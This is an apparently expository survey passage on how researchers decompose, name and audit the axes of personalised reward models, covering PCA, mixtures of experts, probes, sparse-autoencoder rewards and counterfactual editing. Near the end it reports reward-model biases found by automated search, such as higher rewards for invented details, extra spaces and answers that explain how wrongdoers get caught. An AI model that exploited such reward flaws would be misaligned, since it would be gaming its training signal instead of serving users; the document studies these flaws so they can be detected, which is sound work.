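Suppose every rater has the same taste, and the answers they compare differ greatly in length but hardly at all in praise. Principal component analysis of the pooled pairs would make length the first axis, even though it reflects no difference between the raters. If the raters disagreed sharply about praise, the praise axis could still be far down the list.

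The results of Luo and colleagues are consistent with this. Their first component, which had the largest variance, was 73.5% accurate on a general benchmark for reward models, while an ordinary reward model trained on the same data scored 73.3%. This component seems to track broad answer quality, which is closer to a shared preference than to a difference between users.

Two qualities can also occur together so often in answers that people's choices don't show which one they care about. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar simulated raters who gave truthfulness a weight of one quarter and instruction-following three quarters. When the two qualities were uncorrelated in the training data, the reward model was 64.5% accurate on pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better. When the correlation was 0.9, accuracy on such pairs fell to 57.8%. The correlation across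 all of UltraFeedback is 0.63.

Variation between contexts is easiest to see in a mixture of experts, where a router sets the weights from the prompt alone. Two people who ask the same question get the same weights, so the router can't represent a difference between them. Wang and colleagues trained five experts on preferences from Reddit, without topic labels, then checked which prompts went to each. A conventional router spread its weight almost evenly. With added penalties for sparsity and diversity, the experts specialised in academic, professional, cooking and fiction questions. On average, 85% of the prompts that put the most weight on an expert came from its main category, compared with 61% for the conventional model. A question about crushing garlic before cooking put 88% of its weight on the cooking expert.

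In a larger dataset, one expert specialised in requests for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit help. This description covers only the prompts, and the expert could favour either refusals or compliance, so it doesn't show that the expert measures tolerance for harm. *Beyond Routing Weights* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by examining pairs where an expert has a high routing weight and a large gap between its scores for the two answers. These pairs show how the expert judges answers, but not whether people disagree about them.

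Experts that sort text can still help with personalisation. Wang and colleagues found that adjusting the router with 50 examples raised accuracy by 26 percentage points when the "user" was a category such as humour, and by 2.5 points on PersonalLLM's simulated users. The two datasets aren't directly comparable, but the gap is a reason not to treat success on text categories as evidence about individuals.

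Even a real difference between people may exist in only one context. Higashi analysed how 129 people, mainly students, rated art, fashion and landscapes. Raters who opposed the majority's main preference in one domain were no more likely to do so in another. Similarly, if a model learns from someone's cover letters that they like praise, that preference may not apply to their medical questions.

### Learning with and without rater identities

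Barreto and colleagues refitted the last layer of an ordinary reward model to 10 choices from each simulated user, but the refitted model did no better than the unpersonalised one. The reward-feature model, which was trained with rater identifiers, did much better with the same choices.

They conclude that features learned without rater identities can't capture the variety in the population. A plausible explanation is that opposing tastes cancel out in the pooled choices, so an ordinary reward model isn't trained to represent them. But the comparison also changed the number of weights to fit. The final layer of the small language model they used has about 2,000 weights, compared with 32 for the reward-feature model, and 2,000 is a lot to estimate from 10 choices. Some of the gap may therefore come from having too little data to fit the weights, rather than from information missing from the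 features. Reducing the pooled features to 32 before fitting the weights would help separate the two explanations.

The advantage was less consistent when existing reward models served as the raters. Barreto and colleagues used eight such models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM, holding out one at a time as the new user. With 50 choices from the new user, the reward-feature model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases. The researchers suggest that the benefit would be larger for real individuals, because each of these reward models already averages over many people.

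### When everyone brings their own prompts

Rater identifiers aren't enough to show whether the axes record differences between people if no two people judge the same pair. Suppose Mira asks only for help with code and picks detailed answers, while Jonas asks only for condolence letters and picks warm ones. They may have different tastes, or everyone may want detail in code and warmth in condolences. A model with two axes and personal weights can represent the first explanation, and a model with one axis that scores detail in code and warmth in letters, weighted equally for both users, can represent the second. Both models fit every recorded choice, and their predictions differ only when Jonas asks about code or Mira asks for a condolence letter.

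Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured the consequences with HH-RLHF, which contains some prompts about ordinary tasks and others meant to elicit harmful behaviour. Half of their simulated raters judged answers by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. When each group saw only its own kind of prompt in training, all three model designs scored just under 55% on the other kind, close to chance, even though they were told each rater's goal, which a personalised reward model has to infer. Mixing the prompts between the groups improved all three designs. A penalty that discouraged the model from encoding the type of prompt helped further, but it couldn't make up for a complete lack of overlap between the groups' prompts.

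The same confusion can affect an obvious test of personalisation, which is to swap one user's data or weights for another's and see how far accuracy falls. Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic*, tried this with a language model that categorised news articles using each user's history. Replacing the history with a random user's lowered accuracy by 10.1 percentage points. But the swap also changed the topics, and a version of the test using only the articles' category labels reproduced 86% of the loss. Using a user's own history instead of a similar user's improved accuracy by 3.2 points for users in the training data, but by only 0.65 points for new users, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

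A fall in accuracy also doesn't show that personal weights are useful. *Is Personalized Modality Weighting Actually Personalized?* (2026) found that recommender systems could depend heavily on having the right user's weights without consistently doing better than they would with one set of weights for everyone. An audit therefore needs to compare results from a user's own weights with results from the weights of another user who asks about similar things, and with results from a good unpersonalised model.

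Comparing how people respond to the same material can separate taste from topic. In *Personal Salience*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) studied people who had highlighted passages in the same online articles. A reader's past highlights were better than another reader's at predicting which of the marked passages the first reader had chosen, but this advantage shrank about eightfold when the other reader had more similar interests. Most of the personal signal was a stable interest in certain themes. The small remainder could be a difference in style or a finer difference in topic.

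For preference data, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar consider it ideal to assign prompts and answers at random across a representative group of raters. A study could give all raters a small common set of pairs and draw the rest at random, which would still leave room to recruit many people. The common set can't be too small, though, because single judgments are noisy. In another dataset that Higashi analysed, 60 people rated 5,500 faces, and seven of them did so twice. The person-specific part of a rating had a correlation of only 0.12 between the first and second times. Across thousands of faces, however, the pattern of which raters resembled one another was almost perfectly stable.

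## How is an axis given a name?

Even if retraining shows that an axis is stable and shared prompts show that people differ along it, the axis is still only a column of scores, and few users would know what to do with a slider marked "axis 3". To name an axis in an existing reward model, researchers can show a language model the answers at either end of the axis, score the axis on test pairs for known qualities, or look for those qualities in the reward model's internal activity. If they are still designing the reward model, they can train each axis on ratings of one quality, or compute the reward from sparse features that a language model has described.

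### Labels from the extremes

Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the axes PReF had learned. They scored all the answers in their simulated dataset, took a few of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring, and asked which property best separates the two groups. They then asked for the reply to be shortened to a brief contrast.

The labels apply to rotated axes. The researchers ran a principal component analysis on the axis scores before picking the extremes, and GPT-4 named the resulting components. If a developer put these labels on sliders for the original axes, the labels could be wrong.

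Shenfeld and colleagues could check GPT-4's labels because they had built the dataset from seven attributes: length, formality, humour, engagement, politeness, enthusiasm and confidence. They instructed GPT-4o to write answers that showed particular traits. Two of GPT-4's labels, "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", closely match formality and length. They report recovering only some of the attributes, although the model had eight axes. Ordinary answers would probably be harder to label, since few are conspicuously rude or unengaging.

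GPT-4 is also likely to label an axis that has no single meaning. The request is for one key property, so GPT-4 can describe a clear contrast even when the axis is mostly noise or mixes two tastes. If the long answers in the pool are also the formal ones, the label may mention either length or formality, and the auditor can't tell which one raises the score.

Ranking answers to different prompts together can also produce a misleading name. Training only compares answers to the same prompt, so adding 3 points to the axis score of every answer to a legal question would not change any prediction. But it would fill the top of the ranking with legal answers, and GPT-4 might call the axis "Legal vs. Everyday" even if it measures how detailed an answer is. Subtracting each prompt's average score from the scores of its answers before ranking would avoid this, as would showing GPT-4 pairs of answers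 to the same prompt.

Researchers can grade a label by testing how well a language model makes predictions from it. *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (Marks, Abdullah and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that other researchers had used on single neurons. GPT-4 writes a description of a neuron from examples, then uses it to predict how active the neuron will be on each piece of a text. The description's grade is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For a reward axis, a language model could receive only the label and predict which of two new answers scores higher on that axis.

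### Scores on known qualities

An auditor can also measure how well an axis predicts choices that turn on a known quality. Luo and colleagues did this for the first 100 directions of their decomposed reward model, which they call heads. They used five qualities from a collection of preference pairs sorted by quality, with more than 80 pairs for each, and the categories of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models. A head's accuracy is the share of pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. These are the results for the smaller of their two reward models:

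| Quality | Ordinary reward model | Best head | Which head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 69.0% | 96.4% | 9 |
| User-friendliness | 50.6% | 79.8% | 9 and 26, tied |
| Storytelling | 66.2% | 82.5% | 12 |
| Linguistic creativity | 81.7% | 88.5% | 12 |
| Scientific rigour | 88.1% | 88.1% | 34 |
| Safety (RewardBench) | 75.9% | 74.5% | 0 and 8, tied |

Picking the best of 100 heads favours lucky ones, so before calling head 9 the humour axis, we need to know how accurate a head could be by luck alone. If every head guessed at random on each of 80 pairs, a head's accuracy would average 50%, with a standard deviation of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 80), or 5.6 percentage points. The best of 100 such heads would typically score about 2.5 standard deviations above the average, or 64%. The result is about the same if the 100 heads are really 50 directions and their reversals. Luck of this kind can't explain an accuracy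 of 96.4%, or even 79.8%, but it could explain 62%, so a head with that accuracy on some quality shouldn't be named after it.

Random directions in the same embedding are a harder comparison. On humour alone, Luo and colleagues' 100 reweighted random directions were 90.7% accurate, against 97.5% for the principal components. Random directions can do this well if funny and plain answers differ in many coordinates of the embedding, because most directions then pick up part of the difference. Much of head 9's score may therefore come from the embedding rather than from anything distinctive about the head. A fairer test would compare head 9 with the best single direction out of 100 random ones, chosen on the same pairs.

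Even if head 9 passed, "humour" might be too narrow a name for it, since it was also joint best on user-friendliness. A playful, approachable tone would fit both results. Some qualities are also so alike that their test pairs are unlikely to pick out separate axes. Luo and colleagues found that the weights storytelling puts on the 100 heads had a correlation of about 0.87 with those for humour and with those for linguistic creativity.

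No head in the smaller model did better than the ordinary reward model on safety, so this method gives no good reason to call any of them a safety axis. Luo and colleagues didn't examine the heads one by one, and they warn that a head could unintentionally capture harmful preferences. Scores on known qualities would reveal such a head only if someone had written test pairs for that harm.

### Probes on internal activity

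Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Preference Representations*, use probes to find out which qualities reward models represent. Their benchmark, MRMBench, has six tasks: harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. For each task, they take the vector that a reward model computes at the end of an answer, just before the layer that turns it into a reward. They keep the reward model's parameters fixed and train a linear classifier to predict the answer's rating from that vector. The easy version of each task has two classes, such as harmful and harmless, and the hard version adds a class in between.

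The best reward model in their main results averaged 79.6% on the easy version and 67.0% on the hard one, and no model ranked high on all six tasks. Some of the high accuracies may mean little, though. In the easy version, five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and three scored exactly 82.2% on verbosity. Different models are unlikely to make the same number of errors on 1,038 test answers by coincidence. More plausibly, their probes had learned to give the most common label every time. An auditor should always compare a probe's accuracy with the accuracy of that strategy.

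Wang, Huo and colleagues offer a further reason to take probe accuracy seriously. They trained ten reward models, used each to train a language model, and found that probe accuracy correlated with the language model's win rate at above 0.8 on every quality. But the reward models came from only two base models and otherwise differed in their amount of training data, from 50,000 to 400,000 pairs, so more data could have raised both probe accuracy and win rates.

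Even an accurate probe only shows that a property is readable. Whether it affects the reward depends on the last layer, which computes

r = w · h + b

where h is the internal vector, w is a fixed list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose h holds just two numbers, one for how detailed an answer is and one for how formal it is, and w = (1, 0). A probe could read formality perfectly from the second number, yet no change in that number would ever change the reward.

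Nadaf (2026) makes this comparison explicitly in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models. Nadaf extracted a direction for each of six concepts from pairs of contrasting answers and measured its cosine with w. A cosine of zero would mean that moving h along the concept leaves the reward unchanged. In an open reward model called Skywork-Reward, the cosines ran from 0.245 for hedging to 0.340 for agreement. Two random directions in the model's 4,096 dimensions would typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so all six concepts seem to affect the reward. But confidence, at 0.261, is close to the opposite of hedging, and both directions raise the reward. They probably share something that neither name describes, perhaps general answer quality.

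For a personalised reward model, it would be more informative to train the probe on the axis scores alone, because a linear probe is then a set of user weights. If the probe can separate harmful answers from harmless ones, and the model allows negative weights, some setting of the weights would reward harmful answers. A control panel could let a user choose that setting, though the probe doesn't show that any actual user has those weights.

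MRMBench also includes inference-time probing, a method for analysing individual answers. For each quality, Wang, Huo and colleagues group rated answers by label and compute the centre of each group's internal vectors. They take a short distance between a new answer and these centres as a sign that the reward relies on that quality. In one example, a refusal to explain how to make a pipe bomb lay close to the harmlessness centres. This shows that the answer resembles the texts in the harmlessness dataset, but the distance depends on h and not on w, so it would be the same even if harmlessness had no effect on the reward.

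Distance may be more useful as a warning that an answer is unfamiliar. While training a language model, the researchers discarded samples far from every centre. The resulting model won 62.5% of comparisons, against about 57% when they discarded nothing and 54% when they discarded the same number at random.

### Axes with names from the start

Developers can name the axes before training rather than afterwards. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 labelled heads, including honesty, verbosity, safety and code readability. Each head is trained by regression to predict the ratings that answers received for the quality it is named after. The ratings come from eight datasets.

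A head's name therefore means whatever its raters meant by it. ArmoRM has two helpfulness heads, one trained on ratings from 200 people in the United States and the other on ratings from GPT-4. Wang, Xiong and colleagues kept them separate because the raters and their instructions differed. A slider labelled "helpfulness" could control either head, and the two may score the same response differently.

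Ratings can also carry something the name leaves out. The researchers found that most of the heads correlated strongly with verbosity, so someone who raised the weight on honesty could have received longer answers as well. They corrected each head's score r_i with a penalty:

r_i′ = r_i − λ_i r_verbosity

Each λ_i is set so that the corrected score has zero correlation with verbosity across UltraFeedback. Suppose λ is 0.6 for helpfulness, and a long answer scores 0.8 on helpfulness and 0.9 on verbosity, while a short one scores 0.7 and 0.5. Subtracting 0.6 times verbosity from helpfulness gives 0.26 for the long answer and 0.40 for the short one, so the short answer now scores higher. But the correlation is zero only across the dataset as a whole. On medical questions, for example, the corrected score could still favour length or penalise it too much.

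The labels also don't show how much each head counts, because the weights on the 19 heads depend on the prompt, as in other mixtures of experts. Safety can count heavily for a dangerous request and hardly at all for a maths problem. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, against 83.6 for an ordinary reward model of the same size, but this tests the combined reward, not whether the 19 names are accurate.

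Nadaf's measurements give some reason to be cautious about the names. In ArmoRM, the directions for four broad qualities all overlapped, with cosines from 0.34 to 0.95. None of the six concept directions had a cosine above 0.08 with ArmoRM's reward direction, but this depends partly on how that direction was defined. Nadaf averaged the 19 heads and ignored the weights that depend on the prompt.

Other researchers nevertheless use the heads as ready-made preferences. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trains language models on mixtures of two ArmoRM heads and tests them on five, including three not used in training that are meant to represent unseen preferences. If the heads overlap, however, a gain on an unseen head may partly reflect improvement on the qualities already rewarded in training.

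### Rewards built on sparse features

A list of 19 qualities is short, and somebody has to collect ratings for each one. Sparse autoencoders supply thousands of candidate features without any ratings. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model called SARM directly on such features. They trained an autoencoder on activity from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model, attached its encoder at that layer, and discarded the layers above. The reward is then a weighted sum:

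r = Σ z_i w_i

Here z_i is how active feature i is on the answer, and w_i is its learned weight. The largest version has 65,536 features, and at most 192 of them are active for any one answer. GPT-4o reads the texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common.

Unlike a probe's target, a feature with a non-zero weight enters the reward whenever it is active, but its description is uncertain. GPT-4o labelled one positively weighted feature "Ethical considerations", but the three example texts include a stock closing line that tells the user to "feel free to ask" further questions. Another feature, with a negative weight, is labelled "Derogatory and offensive", but one of its examples is advice to live frugally, move house often and use aliases, which is suspicious but not offensive. If a company turned the first label into a slider, users who wanted more attention to ethics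 might just get more polite endings.

The order of training adds to the uncertainty. After training the autoencoder, Zhang, Shi and colleagues froze its encoder but kept adjusting the layers beneath it, so what a feature represents can change. They rightly wrote the descriptions after this step, but by then the training objective no longer encouraged each feature to represent a single subject.

Overall accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions are right. SARM scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, ahead of GPT-4.1 at 72.3, but it still scored 68.4 when a randomly initialised layer replaced the trained encoder. The trained features clearly help, yet a reward model can do fairly well with features that nobody has reason to think are interpretable. There is better evidence from changing the weight of one safety-related feature, which shifted the rewards of safe answers and left most other rewards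 unchanged.

A reward can also use sparse features without giving each one a readable weight. *SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts how often each feature is active on preferred and on rejected answers, then keeps the 128 features most strongly associated with each group. It measures how far the model's internal vector points along each of the 256 features' directions and passes the results to a small neural network, which computes the reward. This method works with as few as 1,000 labelled examples. However, the network can combine the inputs in any way, so a feature that raises the reward of one answer may lower that of another. The inputs also vary when a feature is inactive, while a description based on texts that activate the feature covers only the cases where it is active.

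One way to guard against a bad description is to compare it with the result of a different method. Marks and colleagues did this for language models fine-tuned on feedback. They trained probes on sparse features to predict the feedback, then checked whether GPT-4 had described the features behind positive predictions as relevant to the task.

### What each method needs and what it can miss

| Method | What it needs | What it can miss |
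|---|---|---|
| Labels from the extremes | A varied pool of answers and a language model to compare them | A second property that varies with the first, or the absence of any clear property |
| Scores on known qualities | Test pairs for each quality, and random directions for comparison | Any quality without test pairs |
| Probes | Rated answers and access to the model's internal activity | Whether the reward uses the property |
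| Axes with names from the start | Ratings of every quality, before training | Tastes that are not on the list, and whatever else influenced the ratings |
| Sparse features | A trained autoencoder and descriptions of thousands of features | Texts that activate a feature but don't fit its description |

Of these methods, only labels from the extremes and sparse features can find a preference nobody thought to list. They also depend most on a language model's summary of a few examples. For an existing personalised reward model, an auditor could start with labels from the extremes, write new test pairs for each suggested quality, and score every axis on them. The new pairs should vary one quality at a time, because if the formal answers are again the longer ones, an axis that tracks length will pass a test for formality.

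## How can one test whether the name is right?

A plausible name is only a hypothesis, because a few answers from the end of almost any axis will have something in common. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed this with an early language model in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They listed the ten sentences that scored highest on each single neuron or random direction they tested in the model's activity. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each list, without knowing whether its sentences were top-scoring or randomly chosen. Both found a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 82% of the lists for random directions, but in only 14% of the lists of random sentences.

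BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction tend to resemble each other. The trait they share depends on the texts used. One neuron activated most strongly on questions about the meaning of songs when the sentences came from Quora, and on dated historical events when they came from Wikipedia. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four collections of text. An auditor who names an axis from one pool of answers should therefore repeat the naming with another pool.

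Checking how well a name predicts scores on new texts is stricter, but random components can do well on that too. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) held parts of sparse autoencoders at random values and still got an interpretability score of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) often found similar scores for autoencoders trained on language models with random parameters and those trained on ordinary trained models. A good score shows that a description fits a component, but not that the component matters to the model's judgements. To check that, an auditor needs to see what the component is good at, and what happens when its weight or the answer changes.

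### Three questions about experts

Wang and colleagues audited mixture-of-experts reward models by checking whether the prompts sent to an expert share a description, whether that expert is better than the others on those prompts, and whether new routing weights can fit preferences that the model never saw in training.

Every mixture they compared had the same frozen reward model as its backbone, the same simple experts and router, and the same training data. Only the training objective varied, so it must account for any difference in what the experts learned. The conventional mixture minimises the preference loss alone. The sparse mixture adds three penalties, or regularisers:

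loss = L_preference + 0.5 L_sparse + 0.5 L_balance + 2 L_diverse

- L_sparse is the average of H(π(x)) / log K, where π(x) holds the routing weights for prompt x, K is the number of experts, and H(π) = −Σ π_k log π_k is the entropy. It is 1 when all experts get equal weight and 0 when one expert gets everything.
- L_balance is −H(π̄) / log K, where π̄ is the average of the routing weights over a batch of prompts. It is lowest when all experts get the same total amount of work.
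- L_diverse is the average of corr(Δ_i, Δ_j)² over all pairs of experts, where Δ_k = r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected). It is lowest when the experts' judgements are uncorrelated.

For the question about crushing garlic, the router gave two of the five experts weights of 0.877 and 0.123, which results in a sparsity penalty of 0.23. A router could reduce this penalty to zero by sending every prompt to the same expert, and it did so in trials that used the sparsity penalty without a balance penalty.

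The first comparison used the Reddit preferences without their category labels. The researchers named each expert after the most common category among the 50 validation prompts where it had the most weight. Purity is the share of an expert's top 50 test prompts that belong to that category. Specialisation is the expert's accuracy on the category minus the five experts' average, in percentage points.

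| Model | Purity | Specialisation | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional mixture | 60.8% | −0.43 | 72.9% |
| Sparse mixture | 84.8% | 5.56 | 70.2% |

Academic questions made up 41% of the test set, so an expert that received prompts at random would have a purity of about 41%. The conventional experts had higher purity than that, but they were no better at their own categories than the other experts were. Their names described a slight tendency in how the router assigned prompts, not how the experts judged answers.

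The sparse experts did specialise on average, but an individual expert's name could still be misleading. In one run that Wang and colleagues report in detail, the expert named for fiction was 68.3% accurate on fiction, 8.3 points above the average of the five experts. But it was also the most accurate on academic and professional questions, even though other experts were named for those categories. Its name correctly described the prompts it received, but not what it was best at. The researchers blame the sparse mixture's lower overall accuracy mainly on such mismatches, where the strongest expert for a question doesn't get the most weight.

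Next they trained mixtures of 20 experts on a broader set of preferences with no known categories. One language model described the top prompts for each expert, and another judged whether new prompts fitted the description. The correlation between those judgements and the routing weights averaged 0.38 for the sparse mixture and 0.29 for the conventional one. Specialisation was 15.1 points for the sparse mixture and 0.1 for the conventional one, this time measured on the tenth of prompts that gave each expert the most weight.

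The two measures can give conflicting results for a single expert. One expert in the sparse mixture had a description about technical advice in software engineering, but the correlation was −0.19, so prompts that fitted the description tended to get less weight than those that didn't. Yet the expert was 19.5 points better than average on its own top prompts, so it had a distinct role and the language model had probably misnamed it. The expert for illegal, harmful or sexually explicit requests had one of the best-fitting descriptions, with a correlation of 0.62, but was only 3.4 points better than average on its own top prompts.

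Five annotators also rated a sample of experts from each model. They rated the sparse experts' prompts significantly more coherent than those of the other mixtures. They also rated the sparse experts' descriptions slightly higher, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The evidence that people can see a pattern is therefore stronger than the evidence that the language model named it well.

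### Changing the routing weights

An expert can do well on certain prompts without being responsible for the model's choices there. To test whether an expert was responsible, Wang and colleagues changed the routing weights directly. They used a dataset in which the better answer depends on a criterion, such as clarity or creativity, and reverses when the criterion changes. The prompts included the criterion during training but not during the test. For each criterion, they picked the expert whose top prompts had most often contained it and raised that expert's weight in steps from 0.25 to 1.

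They then took the pairs that the model got wrong with the expert switched off, and measured the share it got right as the expert's weight increased. That share rose steadily and passed 60% at full weight. Averaged over all weights, it was 4.2 points higher than for the best alternative. Few choices that had been right became wrong.

At full weight, the other experts have no influence, so the named expert alone chose wrongly on up to 40% of these pairs. Turning up a randomly chosen expert also changed many choices, so a change alone is weak evidence for a name. The change has to be larger, and more often in the predicted direction, than for a random expert. The same test would work for an axis called "praise". A tester would raise a user's weight on it and check whether best-of-n picks more flattering answers than after an equally large change along a random direction.

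For the third question, the researchers froze the experts trained on the broader dataset and adjusted only the router. With 50 examples, the sparse mixture's accuracy, averaged over seven criteria, rose by 25.8 percentage points to 72.1%, while the conventional mixture's rose by 9.6 points to 53.5%. With five examples, the sparse mixture gained about 14 points. Both mixtures had started below 50% because the better answer on criteria such as humour is often the one that the general reward model ranks lower.

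The result held on a second backbone, a larger model from a different family, where the gains were 36.1 and 21.5 points. It was less clear with training data from Chatbot Arena. The sparse mixture still gained more (21.8 points against 16.4), but the two ended up almost equally accurate, at 79.2% and 78.7%.

Successful recombination shows that the experts are useful building blocks, but not that their names are right. Luo and colleagues' unnamed random directions also adapted well to new categories. For some of the criteria, Wang and colleagues checked which expert gained the most weight. For factual accuracy, it was the one for extracting information from a supplied text, which makes sense. For innovativeness, it was the one for questions with false or absurd premises. Wang and colleagues consider such links plausible, but with 20 descriptions to choose from, a reader could explain almost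 any match after the fact.

All 20 descriptions are about the topic or task of the prompt, such as competitive mathematics, legal advice, code or summaries. The audit therefore shows that a mixture can learn to sort requests and judge them differently, but not that any expert captures a kind of person. On PersonalLLM's simulated users, the sparse mixture gained a little and the conventional one lost 0.7 points, but there were only five users.

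In their follow-up, *Beyond Routing Weights*, Wang and colleagues produced names that sound more like tastes. They had a language model describe the ten answer pairs to which each expert contributed most, rather than the expert's top prompts. One expert trained on Reddit data favoured "blunt, sardonic humor rather than polite, measured replies", and another preferred concise recommendations to long lists. These names also predicted the experts' behaviour on new pairs better than names based on the router. However, on the broader dataset, three of the 20 experts got the same description, about following format instructions exactly.

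Removing an expert rarely changed the model's choice. Even among the pairs where the expert contributed most, the choice reversed only 7.2% of the time on Reddit and 1.3% on the broader dataset. Other experts usually favoured the same answer, so if a company removed an expert with a worrying name, the model could keep making the same choices.

### Editing one property of an answer

A more direct test of a name, called counterfactual editing, is to change the named property in an answer, keep everything else the same, and measure the change in reward. Answers with and without praise, for example, may also differ in length, accuracy or spelling, so comparing their average rewards is easier but less reliable.

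Suppose adding a compliment to the line-by-line review of the cover letter raises its score on the praise axis by 1.5 and lowers its score on the detail axis by 0.2. Mira's reward for the review changes by 1 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.1, and Jonas's by 0.2 × (−0.2) + 1 × 1.5 = 1.46. The two axis changes are more useful for naming than the two rewards. "Praise" is a good name for an axis if editing praise moves that axis a lot and the others very little, and if edits to length or formality barely move it.

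Language models usually do the editing, and they tend to change more than they should. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found a way to correct for this by rewriting each answer twice. They tested it on film reviews, with a property that shouldn't matter at all: whether the review starts with a vowel. They planted typos only in the reviews that did. GPT-4o then rewrote each review to change its first letter, and it fixed the typos without being asked. These are the rewards for one review:

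| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewritten | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewritten back | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel costs 2 points. But comparing the two rewrites, which have both lost their typos, gives the right answer of zero. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite of answer y that has the property, Re(y, 0) for one that lacks it, and R for the reward. The estimated effect is then

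R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)) if y has the property

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if y lacks it

averaged over many answers. As Reber and colleagues planted more typos, the estimate from single rewrites drifted further below zero, while the estimate from double rewrites stayed close to it.

The correction assumes that the side effects are the same in both directions. This holds for fixing typos, which GPT-4o does in either case. But adding praise will often make an answer longer and removing it will make it shorter, so the correction can't separate the effect of praise from that of length. An auditor would have to instruct the model to keep the length constant and check that it did. The correction also assumes that side effects add to the reward separately, so that a typo lowers the reward as much in a flattering answer as in a plain one.

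After the correction, the estimated effects of length, complexity and helpfulness were much smaller for several leading reward models than the estimates from simple averages, and the effect of positive sentiment was larger.

Most plausible explanations of a reward model's scores fail when the answers are edited to test them. In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o why a reward model had scored one answer above another. They then added the trait GPT-4o named to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise that answer's score, and removed the trait from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. Across three reward models, only 35% to 38% of GPT-4o's explanations passed both tests. Smaller models trained on the results of such edits did better, but still only 38% to 48% of their explanations passed.

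He and colleagues used single rewrites. If the rewriting model tidies up whatever it edits, adding a trait will seem to help even when the trait is irrelevant, and removing one will seem to do less harm. Adding a trait did succeed slightly more often than removing one for all three reward models. Requiring both tests to succeed offers some protection, since tidying up makes the removal test harder to pass.

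### Searching for traits nobody listed

Editing can only test a trait that someone has suggested. In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) also automated the suggestions. A language model sees several answers to the same prompt with their rewards, and proposes traits that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Other models edit each trait in and out of sample answers. The method keeps the traits that do best, uses a language model to write variations on them, and repeats the cycle.

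For each trait A, the search measures R(A), the average change in reward when the trait is present, and J(A), how often a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the trait. The trait counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average (R(A) > 0) but the judge prefers the version with it less than half the time (J(A) < 0.5). Final checks use three editing models from different companies because these are less likely to share side effects.

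The researchers ran the search on an open reward model that topped a leading benchmark at the time. Over 20 topics, it produced 17 candidate biases, and ten of them held up for both the reward model and the judge on new prompts. One was a preference for triple spaces between words in answers about politics, which an auditor would be unlikely to think of testing. The search started from a single typo in one sampled answer and tried spelling mistakes, which lowered the reward, then repeated words, which lowered it further, then extra spaces, which raised it. More worryingly, when users asked for help with common unethical behaviour, the reward model favoured answers that described the mistakes that get people caught.

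A trait found this way can still be described too narrowly, and an auditor who stops at that description can miss most of the problem. For questions about made-up events, the search identified short quotations from a named official as a trait that the reward model scored highly. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy suspected a broader problem and tested invented details in general. These raised the reward by 2.5 points on average, although the judge preferred the answers containing them only 16% of the time.

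Searches also miss traits. In a test with planted biases, the language model was most likely to propose the right trait when many of the sampled answers had it and many didn't. A trait absent from every sample can be found only if a variation happens to introduce it. *UNMASK* (2026) looks for shortcuts in the preference data, and on one benchmark it rediscovered known ones, such as length and the wording of refusals. But in one part of the benchmark, none of its 95 candidates survived. There may have been no shortcut to find, or the search may have been unable to express it.

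Nobody seems to have run such a search on the axes of a personalised reward model, but the method would work there too. An auditor could replace the overall reward with the score on one axis and look for any trait that changes it, whether or not the judge disapproves of that trait. If the score for "detail" also rises with invented quotations, the axis needs a different name. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy point out that their approach can find traits that one model rewards and another penalises, for any two models. Two users' weights define two reward models, so running the search on Mira's and Jonas's would find traits on which they differ, without relying on the axes' names.

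## What do people's recorded choices contain, and where do they disagree?

A reward model can learn a dimension for humour only if raters compared answers that differed in humour and their choices depended on it. An auditor can check both conditions from the training data alone. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva et al.) presents a method for this, which turns a set of preference pairs into a short list of features, each with a plain-English description and an estimate of how much it raises or lowers an answer's chance of being chosen.

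They applied it to seven datasets, including Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF, PRISM and a collection of Reddit comments that uses upvotes in place of raters' choices. They first removed non-English prompts and questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths problems.

### From answer pairs to described features

Like Luo and colleagues, Movva and colleagues start from the difference between two answers' embeddings, here a list of 1,536 numbers. A sparse autoencoder converts this list into 32 features, of which about four are non-zero for a typical pair. It is trained to reconstruct the original differences using only the largest feature values in each batch, an average of four per pair. The learned features describe common ways in which answers differ.

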